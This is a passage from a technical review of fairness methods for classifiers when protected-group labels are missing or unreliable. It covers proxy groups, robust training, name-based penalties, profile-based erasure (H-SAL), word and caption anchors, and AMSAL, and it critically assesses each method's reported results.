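These counterexamples prove that proxies can fail, but not how often they do. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested some very crude proxies, several of which were not even guesses at the true group. They aimed for accurate coverage, which means that a classifier selects the same share of each group as is labelled positive in the data. They took a trained classifier and added a constant to the score of everyone in each proxy group, choosing the constants to achieve accurate coverage for those groups. They then measured the average error for the true groups on new data.

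| True groups | Proxy groups | Error with no correction | Corrected using proxy groups | Corrected using true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium and large businesses | Number of photos users posted | 9.3 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Men and women | Five races | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Five races | Men and women | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 16 world regions | Chain businesses or not | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| About 500 content providers | 100 bands by size | 16.1 | 13.9 | 6.3 |

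Every proxy helped, though most gave well under half the improvement that true labels would have given. The results for gender and race come from Adult, a standard dataset of census records used to predict income, where correcting for gender reduced the error across races almost as much as correcting for race itself. The true labels were a weak benchmark, because the constants that removed all the error on the training data still left 2.1 points on new data.

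The same proxies barely helped with another goal, equal true-positive rates. Correcting for race reduced the gap between men and women from 6.0 to 5.6 points, while correcting for gender reduced it to 0.4. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this goal is more fragile because it depends on how the true outcomes are distributed within each group. In another test, with 24 languages and 35 regions, the corrections made coverage worse on new data whether they used true groups or proxies, because some groups had too few examples.

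Their theory guarantees, under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the training objective, that if some models satisfy both the true and proxy constraints, imposing the proxy constraint never moves a model further from that set of models. The proxy constraint may still make the true groups less equal. If no model satisfies both constraints, imposing the proxy can worsen equality and accuracy at once.

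Adding a constant for each proxy group also means that the classifier needs the proxy group as an input for every decision. That is harmless for business photos, but a lender that adjusted scores by guessed race would be using race to decide on loans. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023), Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji tested putting the guesses into a training constraint instead. They trained a network to predict the group from the 20% of records that had true labels, and used its guesses for the rest. The network guessed the group correctly for 85% of people in Adult and 72% in COMPAS. The parity gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

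| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.1% | 0.171 | 68.1% | 0.285 |
| Constraint on true groups | 82.9% | 0.005 | 63.4% | 0.032 |
| Constraint on guessed groups | 82.9% | 0.009 | 63.4% | 0.049 |
| Constraint on confident guesses only | 83.0% | 0.007 | 67.6% | 0.085 |
| Constraint weighted by confidence | 84.6% | 0.032 | 67.2% | 0.027 |

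Using guessed labels removed about 95% of the gap in Adult and 83% in COMPAS, with no more loss of accuracy than using true labels. Methods that used no group information barely reduced either gap. True-positive rates were again harder to equalise. In COMPAS, the gap in those rates was 0.099 with guessed labels and 0.039 with true ones.

Kenfack and colleagues argue that a developer should apply the constraint only to people whose group can be guessed confidently, since a model can hardly discriminate by group among people whose group is difficult to infer. The example with four types of applicant partly supports this. If the constraint covers only the types at 0.9 and 0.1, the model must approve both or neither, and the true gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points, whatever the model does with the other two types. The constraint on thresholded groups allowed a gap of 30 points. On real data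 the benefit was less clear. In COMPAS, using only confident guesses kept much more accuracy than using all of them but left a wider parity gap. Weighting by confidence did very well in COMPAS, but in Adult it gave higher accuracy and a wider gap.

Guessed labels worked so well here, even though counterexamples are easy to construct, probably in part because the models were logistic regressions. These models add up the evidence from each input, so they cannot easily approve the first and third types of applicant while rejecting the second. Gupta and colleagues conjectured that proxies work better with less flexible models, but left the question open. If they are right, these results are weak evidence about large neural networks.

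### Training for the worst case

A developer that distrusts its proxy can train a model to tolerate the proxy's errors. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) uses the error rates to reconstruct constraints on the true groups from the noisy ones. It handles attributes with more than two values and promises a nearly optimal classifier that meets the constraints with high probability. How well the approach works depends on how accurately the errors are described.

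Robust optimisation assumes less, because it needs only an upper limit, γ, on how far each true group can differ from its recorded version. It requires the model to satisfy the constraint for every group within that limit. Suppose a model approves 50% of a recorded group and γ is 0.1. At most a tenth of the group's weight can move from rejected applicants to approved ones, or the reverse, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the example with four types of applicant, a quarter of each proxy group belonged elsewhere. The true rates, 65% and 35%, fell within the range of 25% to 75% allowed by a γ of 0.25.

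This protection doesn't require conditional independence, but guaranteeing exactly equal approval rates this way would force the model to approve everybody or nobody. In practice, a developer has to accept some gap between the rates.

In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), Wu, Lin and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' 2020 method to AUROC, the ranking score from the chest X-ray study. They calculated an AUROC for positives from each group against negatives from each group, and measured the largest difference between any of these scores and the overall AUROC. They proved that if a model satisfies the constraint on the recorded groups, a true group's score can exceed the overall one by at most γ. They also showed that the share of pairs with a wrong label can be used as γ if the errors don't change the group sizes.

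With 10% of the gender labels in Adult flipped at random, the largest difference was 0.079 without any fairness method, 0.035 with the best earlier method and 0.033 with the paper's own method. With 50% flipped, the figures were 0.077, 0.037 and 0.032. The second set of results is weak evidence of robustness, although it looks more impressive. With two groups and half the labels flipped, 1 − *a* − *b* is zero and the recorded gender is random, so information about gender cannot have narrowed the difference. The overall AUROC also fell from 0.913 to 0.898, so the method may have brought the groups together by making the classifier weaker.

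The tests on credit-card default data, which flip 60% to 90% of the labels, are also milder than they look. Flipping 90% of the labels between two groups separates people almost as well as flipping 10%, but with the group names exchanged. The method treats both groups alike, so the exchange makes little difference.

Comparing the method with a version that lacks the robust step shows more clearly what that step adds. The step usually helped a little, but it hurt on bank marketing data with 20% of labels flipped, where the largest difference was 0.105 with the step and 0.087 without it. All these flips were random, so none of the tests covers errors that depend on the content.

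Their experiments on detecting deepfakes come closer to real proxy errors. The dataset, FaceForensics++, contains real and manipulated videos of faces, and its gender labels are guesses. To set γ, Wu and colleagues used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a caption. They counted a gender label as wrong if a caption containing the label matched the image no better than a caption negating it. They estimated an error rate of 2%.

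They also tried the more obvious approach of having CLIP predict everyone's gender and training on its predictions. The largest AUROC difference was 0.0209 for an ordinary detector, 0.0100 for their method without the robust step, 0.0089 with CLIP's labels, and 0.0061 with the dataset's labels and robust training. CLIP's labels therefore did about as well as the dataset's own labels without robust training. Robust training may have done better partly because this test scored every detector against the dataset's guessed labels, which the robust model had trained on and the CLIP version had not. Robust training also beat the earlier methods in a separate test with human-corrected labels, but that test did not include the CLIP version.

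### The privacy objection

More accurate proxies avoid many of these problems, but they also expose people's private information more reliably. A customer who declined to state her race may reasonably object if a bank infers it from her surname and records the result. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend deliberately using inaccurate proxies. They argue that wrong guesses give people some privacy and that a developer can correct for the errors statistically. Their correction worked on COMPAS with proxies that were only about 69% accurate.

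The scaling results partly support this. If a weak proxy's errors are independent of the content, it gives the same erasure direction as an accurate one, and the only drawback is that the developer needs more examples. A bank could add the errors itself by randomly flipping some of an accurate proxy's labels and discarding the originals. This would be safer than using a naturally poor proxy, whose errors are more likely to correlate with income or neighbourhood.

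Inaccurate guesses protect people less when a company can combine several of them. The correction Zhu and colleagues propose needs three proxies. If there are two groups and three independent guesses are each right 69% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 77% of the time. Relying on inaccurate guesses also does little to avoid Europe's ban on processing sensitive data, which covers wrong guesses too.

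To avoid using guesses in the final model, Kenfack and colleagues trained it without any constraint, only on people whose group was hard to predict. This cut the parity gap from 0.171 to 0.106 in Adult but only from 0.285 to 0.272 in COMPAS. The objection still applies, because they have to guess everybody's group to find out whose is hard to predict.

Linear erasure is a more practical safeguard because SAL can find the direction to remove using only the sum of the products of each representation and its proxy label. A company can add these products one customer at a time and delete each guess immediately, so it never holds a list of its customers' guessed races. Enforcing a constraint on approval rates, however, requires the guesses throughout training, and checking the result later requires them again.

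## Using names and profile text in place of labels

BISG uses surnames to estimate race because the two correlate. A training method can also use that correlation directly, by discouraging a model's outputs from varying with people's names. The developer then doesn't have to calculate the probability that a particular customer is Black, or decide in advance that race is the attribute to protect.

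The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) separates methods that use a substitute for a specific group label from methods that leave the groups unspecified or infer them automatically. Leaving the groups unspecified can help when the obvious categories are the wrong ones. In a filter for toxic comments, for example, a writer's dialect may matter more than the writer's race. But a legal audit still has to compare named groups.

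### Penalising what a name predicts

*What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) used names this way to train classifiers that predict occupations. It averaged the word embeddings of the first and last names to represent each person's name. Such embeddings carry a lot of social information. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) grouped names by their embeddings alone and found that the groups differed by race, age and gender.

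As with the penalty on approval rates, training minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty multiplied by its strength, λ. Write *p* for the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, and **n** for the name embedding. The covariance penalty calculates, for each occupation *c*,

**l**_c = average of (*p* − mean *p*)(**n** − mean **n**) over the people in *c*

and averages the lengths of these vectors over all occupations.

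The clustering penalty first sorts the names into *k* clusters of similar embeddings. Let *p*ᵤ be the average of *p* for people in occupation *c* whose names fall in cluster *u*. The penalty for that occupation is

*l*_c = Σ (*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ)² / *k*(*k* − 1)

summed over all ordered pairs of different clusters, and the full penalty again averages over occupations.

Suppose there are four surgeons and the name embedding is a single number. Two have names at +1, and the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for "surgeon". The other two have names at −1 and get 0.5 and 0.3. The covariance is 0.15. With one cluster at each position, the cluster averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the clustering penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. Training reduces either penalty by bringing the two averages together. Because both penalties compare people within an occupation, they target gaps in true-positive rates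 rather than gaps in how many people the classifier calls surgeons.

The covariance and cluster penalties miss different disparities. If names represented by the values −1, 0 and +1 got probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, the covariance would be zero. Three clusters, one for each value, would reveal the disparity. But clusters cannot reveal a gap between men and women if every cluster contains the same mix of both.

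The names appear only in the penalty, so the developer can discard them after training. Romanov and colleagues argue that this also helps people with ambiguous names. A system that guesses gender from names may not recognise that an applicant called Alex is a woman. If the penalty stops the classifier from counting a mention of softball against a software engineer, Alex benefits whatever her name suggests.

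### Census records and biographies

The researchers tested both penalties on the Adult census dataset and the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The balanced rate in the table is the true-positive rate averaged over classes, and the penalties have strength 2.

| Data and penalty | Balanced rate | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 0.795 | 0.299 | 0.120 |
| Adult, clustering | 0.793 | 0.259 | 0.085 |
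| Adult, covariance | 0.790 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| Biographies, none | 0.788 | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Biographies, clustering | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Biographies, covariance | 0.779 | 0.169 | 0.048 |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns, none | 0.785 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns, covariance | 0.775 | 0.108 | 0.046 |

On the Adult dataset, the covariance penalty nearly halved the gender gap and lowered the balanced rate by half a percentage point. Raising the penalty's strength to 6 cut the gender gap to 0.046 and the race gap to 0.038, but lowered the balanced rate by 7.3%. Closing the gender gap completely would have lowered the balanced rate to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

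But the Adult census records have no names, so the researchers sorted real first names into four categories (white or non-white, male or female) and gave each person a random name from the category matching their recorded race and gender. No name belonged to two categories, so a lookup table could have recovered both labels without error. Real names are much less informative. The classifier also received race and gender as inputs, so training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the weights on them, and it did shrink them. The Adult result is therefore closer to a test with true labels than it looks.

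The penalties barely helped on the biographies, which had real names. Deleting first names and pronouns reduced the gender gap far more than either penalty did. Romanov and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the classifier had a weight for each of more than 11,000 words. With a penalty of strength 2, the gender gap was only 0.05 on the training data. The race results are even weaker evidence. The biographies had no race labels, so the researchers assigned each person a race at random, with odds based on the person's names. Random errors in these labels shrink the measured gap, and the test labels came from the same names that the penalty used.

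Names are also a poor guide to some people's gender or race. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticises researchers for linking names to gender and race without checking whether the link is valid. Three of its authors are trans and expect the usual inference methods to misclassify their names. A name penalty never assigns anyone to a group, but it still relies on names and groups being related on average.

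A developer without names can use ordinary input features that are related to the protected attribute. *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (2021) penalises the correlation between these features and a model's predictions. Somebody has to choose the features, so this method requires the developer to have an attribute in mind.

### A smaller gap with more leakage

Romanov and colleagues say that leaving names out of the finished classifier avoids concerns about treating people differently because of their group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley had already challenged this reasoning in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), for methods that use true labels in training. If the finished model does not take the group as an input, it can equalise outcomes only by using other inputs that correlate with the group.

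Researchers simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women had longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired. In real university admissions data with artificial discrimination against women added, the same training method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women. A name penalty has a different target, but it also works through inputs that correlate with the group, so it could harm some of the people it is meant to help.

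Deep networks may even learn the group in order to equalise outcomes. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on celebrity photographs with a penalty on the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. In 71 of the 72 pairs of task and protected attribute they tried, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier for a linear probe to read from the network's last layer. In one case the probe identified gender with 98% accuracy. These experiments used true labels, but a penalty based on names could have the same effect. A developer that needs the readout constraint therefore cannot rely on a penalty that only narrows gaps.

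### Erasing what a profile predicts

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to erasure. Its method, H-SAL, is a version of SAL that replaces the label with a user's self-description. Some of the same researchers had already relaxed the need for labels in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023), which uses labels not matched to individual examples.

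H-SAL has three steps:

1. A language model encodes the main text as a list of numbers, **x**, and the author's profile as another list, **h**.
2. The developer computes the cross-covariance Ω = (1/*n*) Σ **x**ᵢ**h**ᵢᵀ. This is a table with a row for every number in **x** and a column for every number in **h**.
3. As in SAL, the developer removes from every representation the *k* directions that vary most strongly with the profiles.

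Like other linear erasers, H-SAL needs no extra information to process new text once it has been fitted, not even the author's profile. It can also remove many more directions than SAL. Shao and colleagues explained when they introduced SAL that it can find no more directions than the label has dimensions, so a label with two values gives at most two. A profile encoded with BERT could give up to 768.

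The extra directions may have nothing to do with the guarded attribute. In the earlier example of the four points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), the first coordinate could encode the author's group and the second expertise. If the profile encodes each as +1 or −1, Ω has a strength of 2 along the group direction and 1 along the expertise direction, so removing one direction removes the group. But if the profile gives expertise three times the weight, the strengths are 2 and 3. Removing one direction then deletes expertise and leaves the group perfectly readable, and removing two leaves nothing. H-SAL ranks directions by how strongly text and profile vary together, which need not match how much each direction reveals about the guarded attribute.

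### What the correlations guarantee

Shao, Zhao and colleagues justify using the profile as an intermediary with a bound on correlations. Let *a* be the strongest correlation between the input and the profile, and *b* the strongest between the profile and the guarded attribute, after rescaling all three so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If both correlations involve the same direction in the profile, the input and the attribute must have a correlation of at least

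*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

or zero, if that expression is negative. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72 − 0.26, which guarantees at least 0.46. Two correlations of 0.6 give 0.36 − 0.64, which guarantees nothing.

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so the bound comes from adding angles. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to angles of about 26° and 37°. The angle between the input and the attribute is therefore at most about 63°, and their correlation is at least 0.46. Two correlations of 0.6 correspond to about 53° each, which add up to more than a right angle, so the input and the attribute may be uncorrelated. Two equal correlations must exceed about 0.7 to guarantee a positive correlation. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that the two correlations alone give no tighter bound. For randomly chosen variables, however, the expected correlation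 is the product of the two, which is 0.36 when both are 0.6.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the two correlations involve different directions in the profile. If the cosine of the angle between those directions is 0.9, it falls from 0.46 to 0.03.

More importantly, the bound covers the original correlation between the input and the attribute, whereas a developer needs to know how much remains after erasure. Suppose the input has two unrelated coordinates, group *z* and expertise *w*, each equal to +1 or −1, and the profile is the number 0.8*z* + 0.6*w*. The profile has a correlation of 0.8 with the group, and the bound correctly guarantees that the input's correlation with the group is at least 0.8. H-SAL removes the direction (0.8, 0.6) and leaves 0.8*w* − 0.6*z*, which still has a correlation of −0.6 with the group. This remainder also takes a different value for each combination of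 *z* and *w*, so a flexible probe can recover the group every time.

H-SAL would defeat every linear probe under two stricter conditions. The errors in a linear prediction of the group from the profile would have to be unrelated to the input, and the developer would have to remove every direction in the representation that varies with the profile. Because each profile contains hundreds of numbers, the second condition could mean removing most of the representation.

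### A test on Stack Exchange

The same paper introduces a benchmark from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. A classifier uses a question's title and an answer to predict whether the answer's score reached a threshold of two or three, depending on the site. H-SAL uses the "About Me" text from the answerer's profile. The researchers measured gaps by country, gender, display name, reputation (a score based on other users' votes) and engagement (how active the user is). No user appeared in both the training and test data.

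They compared H-SAL, which removed 50 directions, with SAL using the labels and with a control that removed 50 random directions. SAL removed only as many directions as there were groups, two for gender and five for country. The table shows some of the gaps in true-positive rate, in percentage points, averaged over BERT and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For attributes with more than two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' rates.

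| Attribute and site | No erasure | Random directions | SAL with labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

H-SAL's country results on StackOverflow are impressive for a method that never used anyone's country. On the English site, though, it left an engagement gap of 6.5 points, only about a point smaller than the gap left by removing random directions. Results also varied by model in ways the averages don't show. H-SAL cut the country gap there from 13.0 to 6.3 points with BERT but increased it from 6.5 to 10.9 with Llama.

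The random control shows that deleting 50 arbitrary directions is not enough to narrow the gaps. However, covariance tends to be larger along directions in which the representations vary a lot, and deleting those might narrow the gaps whatever the profiles contained. A stronger control would pair each answer with the profile of another user, chosen at random, before computing Ω.

### Does profile text match true labels?

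Shao, Zhao and colleagues conclude that profile text often matches or outperforms explicit labels. Across 20 combinations of site and attribute, H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 and tied in two. When H-SAL removed only five directions, it beat SAL in seven. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from removing more of the representation.

However, H-SAL was less accurate than SAL in all 20 combinations. In the country test on Mathematics, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with H-SAL and to 60.9% with SAL. Half the answers were helpful, so guessing would score 50%, and H-SAL lost over a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that projecting out one direction also shrinks every direction that overlaps with it, which helps explain such losses. If the cosine between two directions is 0.8, removing one leaves only 36% of the other's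 squared length.

Some of the smaller gaps may just reflect a weaker classifier, so a fairer comparison would hold accuracy equal. A weaker classifier can hardly explain the country result on StackOverflow, though, where accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 65.1% while the gap shrank by more than four-fifths. H-SAL can also erase several attributes at once, whereas SAL needs a separate run for each. On StackOverflow, H-SAL reduced the reputation gap from 8.6 to 0.3 points and the display-name gap from 4.9 to 1.3.

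Some of the "true" labels are proxies. The researchers inferred gender by matching display names to a list of baby names from England and Wales, and formed the display-name groups by clustering embeddings. Display name is the only attribute for which H-SAL beat SAL on all four sites, but the profiles barely predict a name's cluster. On StackOverflow, always guessing the largest cluster would be right for about 38% of the test data. Probes trained on the profiles were right 38% of the time with BERT and 30% or less with the other two models. H-SAL therefore probably narrowed the gap between name groups by removing something other than information about names.

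The gender results are too noisy to support either side. The StackOverflow test set has 854 examples of each gender, so if half are helpful answers, the standard error of a true-positive-rate gap is about 3 points. The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 could easily be chance, and so could H-SAL's small improvements on the other sites, where most of the gender test sets are even smaller.

All these results concern gaps in errors, so they are relevant to the parity constraint but not to leakage. Projection cannot add information to a representation, so H-SAL avoids the problem Lohaus and colleagues found with penalties. But after H-SAL removes 50 directions from a BERT representation, 718 remain, and a probe might still be able to predict the user's country from them. The benchmark includes the country labels needed to test this.

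## Working from a few labelled examples or from population totals

H-SAL needs a profile for every example. A developer can instead start from an anchor, which is a small amount of trusted information such as a pair of words, a caption, a few dozen labelled examples or a census total. The anchor determines where the attribute lies in a representation, and the developer then organises the unlabelled data around it.

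### Pairs of words

The oldest anchors are pairs of words such as "she" and "he". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word embeddings trained on Google News. Subtracting the embedding of "he" from that of "she" gives a direction, and a word's position along it measures how strongly the word is associated with one gender or the other. Of the occupations, "homemaker" and "nurse" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro" and "skipper" lay furthest towards "he".

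A single pair of gendered words is unreliable because words have other uses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and officials can "grandfather" a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for 100 words that are male or female by definition, then checked whether each lay closer to the correct member of a pair. This test was correct for 75% of the words with "Mary" and "John", and for 93% with "daughter" and "son". They therefore took the differences within ten pairs and found the single direction that accounted for most of the variation among them.

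They then removed this direction from words that should be neutral. If gender is the horizontal axis and "nurse" lies at (0.6, 0.8), removing gender gives (0, 0.8), and restoring the original length gives (0, 1). They did not change words such as "queen" and "father", so the developer needs to know which words may keep their gender as well as which word pairs define the gender direction.

Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that classifiers could still accurately predict the gender associated with a word after this treatment, as *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* recounts. Ten pairs identify the direction they share, but other directions may also reveal gender.

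### Captions as anchors for photographs

CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so a developer can use words to locate gender in unlabelled photographs. An early method took the representations of two prompts, one for each gender, and projected out both what they had in common and what separated them.

Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes "doctor", so that "a photo of a male doctor" lies at (1, 1) and "a photo of a female doctor" at (−1, 1). These two points span the whole plane, so projecting out both also deletes "doctor". *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets only the difference between the prompts, (2, 0), which leaves "doctor" intact. It also uses a language model to rephrase each prompt ("a man doctor", "a masculine doctor") and averages the results.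 In an image-search test, its measure of gender skew fell from 20.3 to 13.4 with one phrasing per group and to 11.8 with the rephrasings included.

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, dealt with another problem, which is that a user may want gender in the result. When they removed gender from CLIP by projection and used it in an image generator, requests for a woman in a given occupation produced a woman only 58% of the time. SANER corrects only captions that don't mention gender, in three steps:

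1. Take an ordinary caption, such as "A woman is eating salad", and replace "woman" with "person".
2. Write a female and a male version of the same caption by swapping words.
3. Train a small network to adjust the representation of the neutral caption until it is equally similar to both versions.

Two further penalties keep the adjusted representations close to the originals and matched to the right images. Training used about 170,000 captioned photographs and no gender labels, but it needed lists of gendered words.

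In searches of face photographs by occupation, SANER reduced the average gender skew from 33.7 to 14.5. A single search would score 33.7 if 70% of its top 1,000 results showed the same gender, and 14.5 if 58% did. Projection raised the skew to 37.4, and a method trained on labelled faces reduced it only to 29.9. SANER reduced age skew much less, from 121.1 to 112.6.

In image generation, SANER reduced the more common gender's share of the pictures for an average occupation from about 86% to 78%, which leaves most of the imbalance. When a prompt specified a gender, the images always showed it. SANER changes only the text side of CLIP, so anyone can still read gender from the image representations. When Lian and colleagues used their own method to correct only text or only images, the skew in their search test was about 13.4, compared with 11.8 when they corrected both.

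### Words or labelled examples?

A developer with a few labelled texts could use them instead of a word list to find the attribute. In 2025, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer compared three approaches in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*. One defined each group by the average embedding of words for it, minus the average over all groups. Another trained a linear classifier on labelled examples, which gives a direction called a concept activation vector. The third was a concept bottleneck, a network with a layer that must predict the group before the network makes its main prediction.

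They scored the two trained methods by F1, which combines the share of group members a method finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, where every text has a gender label, the methods scored 0.91 and 0.92. On online comments, most of which mention no protected group, they scored 0.38 and 0.43.

Training worked best for groups that appeared often in the data, while the directions defined by words worked better for marginalised groups than for majorities. Training's weaker results on rare groups are a problem for anyone relying on a small labelled sample, because the groups with the fewest examples are often those the developer most wants to protect. Schröder and colleagues concluded that none of the three approaches was convincing without further work.

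### Knowing only the totals

An anonymous staff survey might tell a company that 30% of its employees are women without telling it which ones. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* introduced a method for this situation, called AMSAL. It needs either a list of attribute values that nobody has matched to the examples, or just the approximate share of each group. It has five steps:

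1. Assign the values to the examples at random.
2. Calculate the cross-covariance Ω as if this assignment were correct, and find its strongest directions.
3. Reassign the values to agree with those directions as closely as possible, while keeping each group within 20% to 30% of its known size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 100 times.
5. Erase the final directions with SAL.

Take the points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) again, with 100 people at each. The first coordinate encodes the group, and the developer knows that each group contains half the people. Suppose the random start gives the label +1 to 60 people at (2, 1), 50 at (2, −1), 50 at (−2, 1) and 40 at (−2, −1), and −1 to everyone else. The average labels at the four points are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2, so

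Ω = ¼ [0.2(2, 1) − 0.2(−2, −1)] = (0.2, 0.1).

Multiplying each point by this direction gives scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. The developer gives +1 to the higher-scoring half of the people, which puts everyone in the right group. The next Ω is (2, 0), and SAL removes the horizontal axis, as it would with true labels. The method might swap the two groups' labels, but that would not change the axis.

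The method can get stuck on a wrong solution from a different start. If the people whose second coordinate is 1 happen to get slightly more +1 labels, equally on the left and the right, Ω points vertically. The method then splits people by their second coordinate and keeps that split. The covariance of that solution is 1, compared with 2 for the correct one, so the researchers ran the method from three random starts and kept the result with the largest covariance.

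The paper proves that the true assignment very probably has more covariance than a random one, but the proof doesn't rule out a wrong assignment with even more.

### AMSAL against true labels

The researchers compared AMSAL with SAL given the true labels, and with *k*-means, a standard method that groups similar examples without using the totals. For gender, they also tried guessing each person's label from lists of male and female words.

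On word embeddings, both AMSAL and *k*-means assigned every word correctly. This was an easy test, because the researchers had chosen the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she". They called this standard dataset trivial to debias.

On BERT representations of the biographies, AMSAL assigned 85% of people correctly and *k*-means 100%. SAL then narrowed the true-positive-rate gap from 0.20 to 0.18 with either assignment. But SAL did no better with true labels, so we can't use this test to compare the two assignment methods.

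FastText, an older way of representing text, gave a more useful comparison. The table includes a second eraser, iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats.

| Source of gender labels | Accuracy after SAL | Gap after SAL | Accuracy after INLP | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 77% | 0.20 | 77% | 0.20 |
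| True labels | 76% | 0.12 | 74% | 0.09 |
| Word lists | 76% | 0.12 | 74% | 0.10 |
| AMSAL's assignment | 74% | 0.17 | 73% | 0.21 |
| *k*-means | 73% | 0.17 | 69% | 0.19 |

AMSAL assigned the correct label to only about 55% of people here, barely better than chance, and gave less than half the benefit of true labels. The word lists did almost as well as true labels, but the comparison unfairly favoured them because the dataset's gender labels came from a similar list, and the two agreed for over 96% of people. There is no equally good word list for age or race.

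AMSAL looked better on a set of about 3,000 Twitter messages from users who had stated their age and gender. The task was to predict sentiment on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured how unevenly the errors were spread across groups. AMSAL reduced this unevenness from 0.031 to 0.026 for age and from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender. Using true labels reduced it to 0.029 and 0.003. There is no obvious reason why guessed assignments would beat true ones, and all these differences are small for data from 817 users.

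### When the assignment finds the task

AMSAL looks for the split of the right size with the most covariance. In the four-point example, that split was the guarded attribute. If the first coordinate had encoded the task and the second the guarded attribute, AMSAL would have erased the task and left the guarded attribute untouched.

This happened in a second Twitter test of classifying messages as positive or negative, with race, which earlier researchers had inferred from location, as the guarded attribute. Half the messages were positive and half came from each racial group, so the totals could not be used to tell one split from the other. AMSAL's assignment and the alternatives matched sentiment 74% to 76% of the time, but race only 55% to 59%. After erasure with AMSAL, sentiment accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, close to chance, and the gap between racial groups grew from 0.14 to 0.17. With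 true labels, SAL kept accuracy at 76% and reduced the gap to 0.11.

The developer can catch this failure without any race labels. The paper recommends comparing the assignment with the task labels, which the developer already has, before erasing anything. If the two match closely, erasure is likely to ruin the classifier. A poor match is less informative, because the assignment might reflect some third attribute, such as the topic of the message.

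The researchers suggest that it helps if the totals for race and sentiment differ. They repeated the test with 80% of messages in one sentiment class and race still evenly split, and report that the method then distinguished race from sentiment fairly consistently. But AMSAL still cut the classifier's F1 score, averaged over both classes, from 0.66 to 0.49, where always choosing the larger class would score 0.44.

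A small seed set of correctly labelled examples can also help choose among AMSAL's candidate assignments. The assignment that is most accurate on the seed examples is kept, instead of the one with the most covariance. On BERT biographies, this raised the accuracy of the assignment from 85% to 99%. In the balanced Twitter test it hardly helped, and sentiment accuracy still fell to 57%. A seed set used this way can only select from the assignments AMSAL produces, so it can't find a good one if they all follow sentiment.

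The seed sets were not very small either. They contained 20% of the training examples, which would be 6,000 of the 30,000 biographies used to fit the erasers. That is more than SAL needed in the earlier Twitter experiment, so a developer with that many labels should probably fit SAL to them directly and use AMSAL only with far fewer.

### Reserving a place for a concept

Word pairs, captions and AMSAL are all used to look for an attribute in a model that is already trained. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose where a concept will go and train the model to put it there. Their models are autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. These networks compress colours into vectors of four or five numbers, which they rescale to length 1. Fraser and Wielopolski aim to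 put red at **v** = (1, 0, 0, 0) so that it is easy to remove later.

Training minimises the error in rebuilding the colours plus several penalties on the representation **z**:

- Attraction adds 1 − **z**·**v** for each colour labelled red, which is zero when the colour points exactly along **v**.
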